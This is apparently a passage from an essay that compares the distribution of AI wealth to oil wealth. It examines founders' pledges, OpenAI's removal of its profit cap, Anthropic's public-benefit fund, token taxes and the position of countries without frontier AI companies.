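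Altruism may not be the only motive for these pledges, either. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, points out that Anthropic announced its fund just before it sold shares to the public, while opinion was turning against AI. The same week, Elon Musk promised to give one share of SpaceX "to every kid in America" next year, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). An oil monarch who announced new benefits during a wave of discontent would appear to be buying goodwill, and it is fair to suspect a company of the same. If the donors are motivated partly by worry about the public, they may stop giving when they no longer have reason to worry.

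The founders' pledge also leaves their power almost intact. A special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, and each founder has a say in how those votes are cast as long as they keep at least 2% of the shares they had at the offering. A founder could therefore give away 98% of those shares and still help control the company (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). A separate trust can appoint a majority of the board, which limits the founders' control. But the public has no vote in the trust or the company, so the arrangement shares income with the people it is supposed to benefit without giving them any power.

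### Private companies under elected governments

Most oil rulers took control of their industry and received the money directly. AI companies are private, and the leading American ones answer to a government that voters can remove. Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that this government could tax the companies, seize them or forbid them to automate jobs. Leicht expects technology companies and moderate politicians to offer people enough to prevent such drastic measures. Americans who fear becoming a permanent underclass may therefore be among the best protected people in the world.

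*AI economy terminates as petrostate?*, a blog post Greenspun wrote to reassure a friend who owned a building in San Francisco, offers an optimistic version of the oil comparison. If machines produced everything, Greenspun reasons, the government could nationalize the 20 most successful AI companies, as Venezuela did its oil industry. It could then house and feed everyone, as Kuwait does, and the friend would still collect rent. But Greenspun asks readers to ignore Venezuela's later history, and Kuwait has been revoking the citizenship of tens of thousands of people it used to support. Nationalization would also give the government the kind of income that seems to have helped oil rulers stay in power.

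The United States has already shown that it can pressure AI companies. Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November.

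So the state has leverage, but in this case it used that leverage to avoid limits on its own actions. The government punished the company for requesting the restrictions, which would have protected citizens from surveillance. However, officials who answer to voters arguably have a better claim than a company's executives to decide how an army uses its equipment, and the appeals court accepted that a supplier able to influence its models could be a security risk. Whether the state's leverage serves citizens depends on how well they can control its officials. The split between the courts suggests that officials still face some limits.

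The US government has also used this leverage to gain earlier or tighter control of the technology, without providing any income to citizens. According to Leicht, an executive order gave the government exclusive access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their release. In a separate dispute with Anthropic over cybersecurity, the administration used export controls that effectively cut off global access to the company's Claude Fable 5 model.

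AI companies can also influence the government. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and other companies could spend as much to oppose them. A rich enough industry could capture the government, as Beblawi thought private owners of a rent might. A good test is whether governments manage to raise the AI industry's taxes as its profits grow. If profits soared but corporate taxes' share of government revenue stayed near its present level, people outside the government would be gaining little from the state's leverage over the industry.

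### People who already live without working

Democracies support many people who will never work again. About 70 million Americans receive Social Security, which pays pensions and disability benefits mainly out of taxes on other people's wages. A government that invested only in productive citizens would have cut these payments long ago. Elected politicians rarely try, because retired people vote and younger people expect to rely on the payments when they are old.

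This is probably the best evidence that people can keep a share of income without being economically useful. If AI put most adults out of work, the people who needed support would be most of the electorate. Like the poor majority in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, they could set taxes without threatening a revolt, as long as the government kept obeying election results.

Retired people, though, have some advantages that the permanently unemployed might lack. They paid in for decades, and most voters think they earned their pensions. Governments are often less generous to people of working age who have no job. Workers also fund pensions knowing that their parents receive them and that they will too one day, whereas a handful of AI owners might see the payments only as an expense. And the right to vote does not guarantee recipients the full amount, as Alaskans have found with their dividend.

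The case for expecting AI wealth to be shared more widely than oil wealth will look much stronger if, over the next few years, voters in democracies provide for people who lose their jobs to AI as reliably as they do for pensioners. If payments to these people shrink and the conditions attached to them grow, it will be harder to believe that a larger group would fare better.

### Promises made before they are needed

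The money for those payments would have to come from somewhere new, since taxes on wages would shrink along with wages. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood estimate the most that a government could raise from labor taxes, as a share of GDP, with the formula:

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

*α* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, including AI, and *ε* measures how sharply taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If *ε* is 1 and workers get 60% of income, roughly the share in the United States, the limit is 37.5% of GDP. If workers get only 10%, the limit falls to about 9%.

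Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose that governments tax tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write and that companies bill customers for. A 10% token tax would raise 10 cents from each $1 of AI use. To avoid discouraging investment, the tax would apply to final consumers and not to businesses that use AI to make something else. Companies below a certain revenue would be exempt.

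Cloud providers would check the token counts, because AI companies could report fewer than they sold. If a provider couldn't verify the number, it would charge a standard rate for that type of model. Irwin and colleagues borrow this idea from Norway's taxation of oil. As a last resort, the company would have to let auditors see how its model produced the text. Reliable outside checks and fair standard rates don't exist yet, and a business that runs a free model on its own computers could avoid the tax.

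Irwin and colleagues argue that governments should adopt the tax before AI income removes their reason to care about citizens. In support, they say that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman "live in abject poverty". This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have used oil money to support their citizens while denying them power. The case for acting early still holds, but it should address the danger that people might be unable to enforce their claim to what they receive.

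A token tax is also limited by its design. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish two economies. In the first, people no longer earn much but still do most of the consuming, so a tax on final human consumption works. In the second, AI systems also consume most of what they produce, so there would be little human consumption left to tax. This second economy is close to Drago and Laine's worst case.

Governments and companies have also proposed or tried wealth funds, equity stakes and limits on investors' profits. All can sound permanent when announced, so it helps to ask who could reverse them.

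| Commitment | Who could undo it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's pledge | The founder | Reputation |
| Cap on investors' profits | The company's board and investors | Regulators, where a charity has a claim |
| Fund the company owns | The company | Its own rules |
| Equity stake held by a charity | The charity's board | Charity law |
| Shares given to individuals | Each owner, by selling | Property law, against anyone else |
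| Token tax | The legislature, perhaps under foreign pressure | Voters |
| Public wealth fund | Whoever can change its rules | A constitution, in the best case |

OpenAI's profit cap is the clearest warning that promises to share AI wealth can be weakened. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that under the company's old structure, any profit above 100 times what investors had put in would have gone to the nonprofit, so someone who invested $10 million could have made at most $1 billion. The promise was meant for a future in which AI makes a few people immensely rich, but *The Economist* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had already agreed to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have taken it to about 620 times by 2035.

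In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the cap on investors' returns. The foundation instead received 26% of the company in ordinary shares, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cap had limited investors to $1 trillion in total. If the company made $1 trillion, the foundation would have received nothing under the cap, and its 26% would now bring it $260 billion. If the company made $10 trillion, the foundation would have received $9 trillion under the cap and would now get $2.6 trillion. The new arrangement is better for the foundation if the company does moderately well, and much worse if the company comes to dominate the economy.

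Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that most of the money OpenAI might ever make lies in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion, so the nonprofit was giving up most of what it had. He thought a fair exchange would have left it with more than half the shares. OpenAI did add a warrant, which gives the nonprofit a right to more shares and will be valuable if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That would make up some of the difference. In a letter quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the cap on investors' returns had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". That may be true, but the cap would have reduced investors' returns only if they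 were enormous.

The directors unanimously approved the change after almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The officials' involvement helped the foundation keep the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. But almost all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so it is hard to say how often the foundation would overrule the company.

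Anthropic's fund has fewer formal outside checks. It is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. The fund might make large donations or pay money directly to groups such as displaced workers. The board can also add 2% of Anthropic's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. All of this is at Anthropic's discretion. Anthropic has promised more detail on the fund's governance, but so far nobody outside the company has an obvious right to a payment.

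Shares that people own themselves are harder to take back, because courts usually protect them like other private property. But people can easily lose them by selling. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies, and many people, short of cash during high inflation, sold theirs cheaply. Nobody can sell their part of a public fund like Alaska's, but politicians decide how much it pays out.

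People who might lose their leverage are best placed to demand a constitutional fund or a legal right to payments while they still have that leverage. But someone has to enforce even a constitution. If officials and soldiers no longer had to come from the public, a law written in 2027 might protect people only as long as whoever controlled the machines chose to obey it.

### Countries without AI companies

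By Leicht's count, 193 countries have no frontier AI company to tax or regulate. Their citizens can't vote for the American politicians who could share the proceeds, and the new tax revenue would go to the United States. These countries could still lose export markets and jobs to companies that use AI elsewhere. Leicht expects most of the richer ones to stay fairly well off by today's standards but fall further behind and lose influence.

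Access to the best AI has become uncertain. When Anthropic released its Mythos model to a limited group in April 2026, the first list of recipients included no company or government outside the United States. When Anthropic planned to expand the list, the US government intervened. By late May, a handful of American companies had had access to the most capable model for two months. Oil exporters have sometimes cut off customers too, but those customers could usually find another producer, whereas the best AI has very few suppliers.

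A token tax would help because each country would collect it where people use the AI rather than where the data center is. The revenue might be modest. If 50 million people together spent $5 billion a year on AI, a 10% tax would raise at most $500 million a year, or $10 per person. The bigger obstacle is political. When European countries taxed the digital services of mostly American companies, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries adopt the tax together, since the European Union has passed technology laws despite American opposition.

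Leicht would rather see countries bargain for access than try to build rivals to the American models. They could offer land, electricity and permission to build data centers in exchange for a guaranteed share of the AI those centers run. If the United States broke such a deal, it would lose computing power that its companies had already paid for. Countries that make something the industry can't do without, such as the Netherlands with its chipmaking machines or Taiwan with its chips, have an even stronger position. Many poor countries have neither the resources to host data centers nor a product the industry depends on.

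Hosting data centers could also have the same political effects as oil. The fees would come from abroad, require few local workers and go largely to the government, so they would meet all of Daoud's tests for rent. A long lease with an American company could make it easier for a ruler who already ignored his citizens to keep doing so.

Philanthropy may reach poor countries more easily than taxes do, since a donor doesn't need to satisfy voters at home. Many AI donors favor causes abroad. GiveWell directs money to health and antipoverty programs. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected more money for such work. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has been arranging a supply of $15 mobile phones so more people can receive payments.

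The slightly altruistic ruler's $99 billion would come to only $12 for each person on Earth, but about $124 for each of the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, or about six weeks' income for someone living on $3 a day. That would do far more good than $300 would do for an American, but the recipients would have even less power than Americans to make the ruler keep paying.
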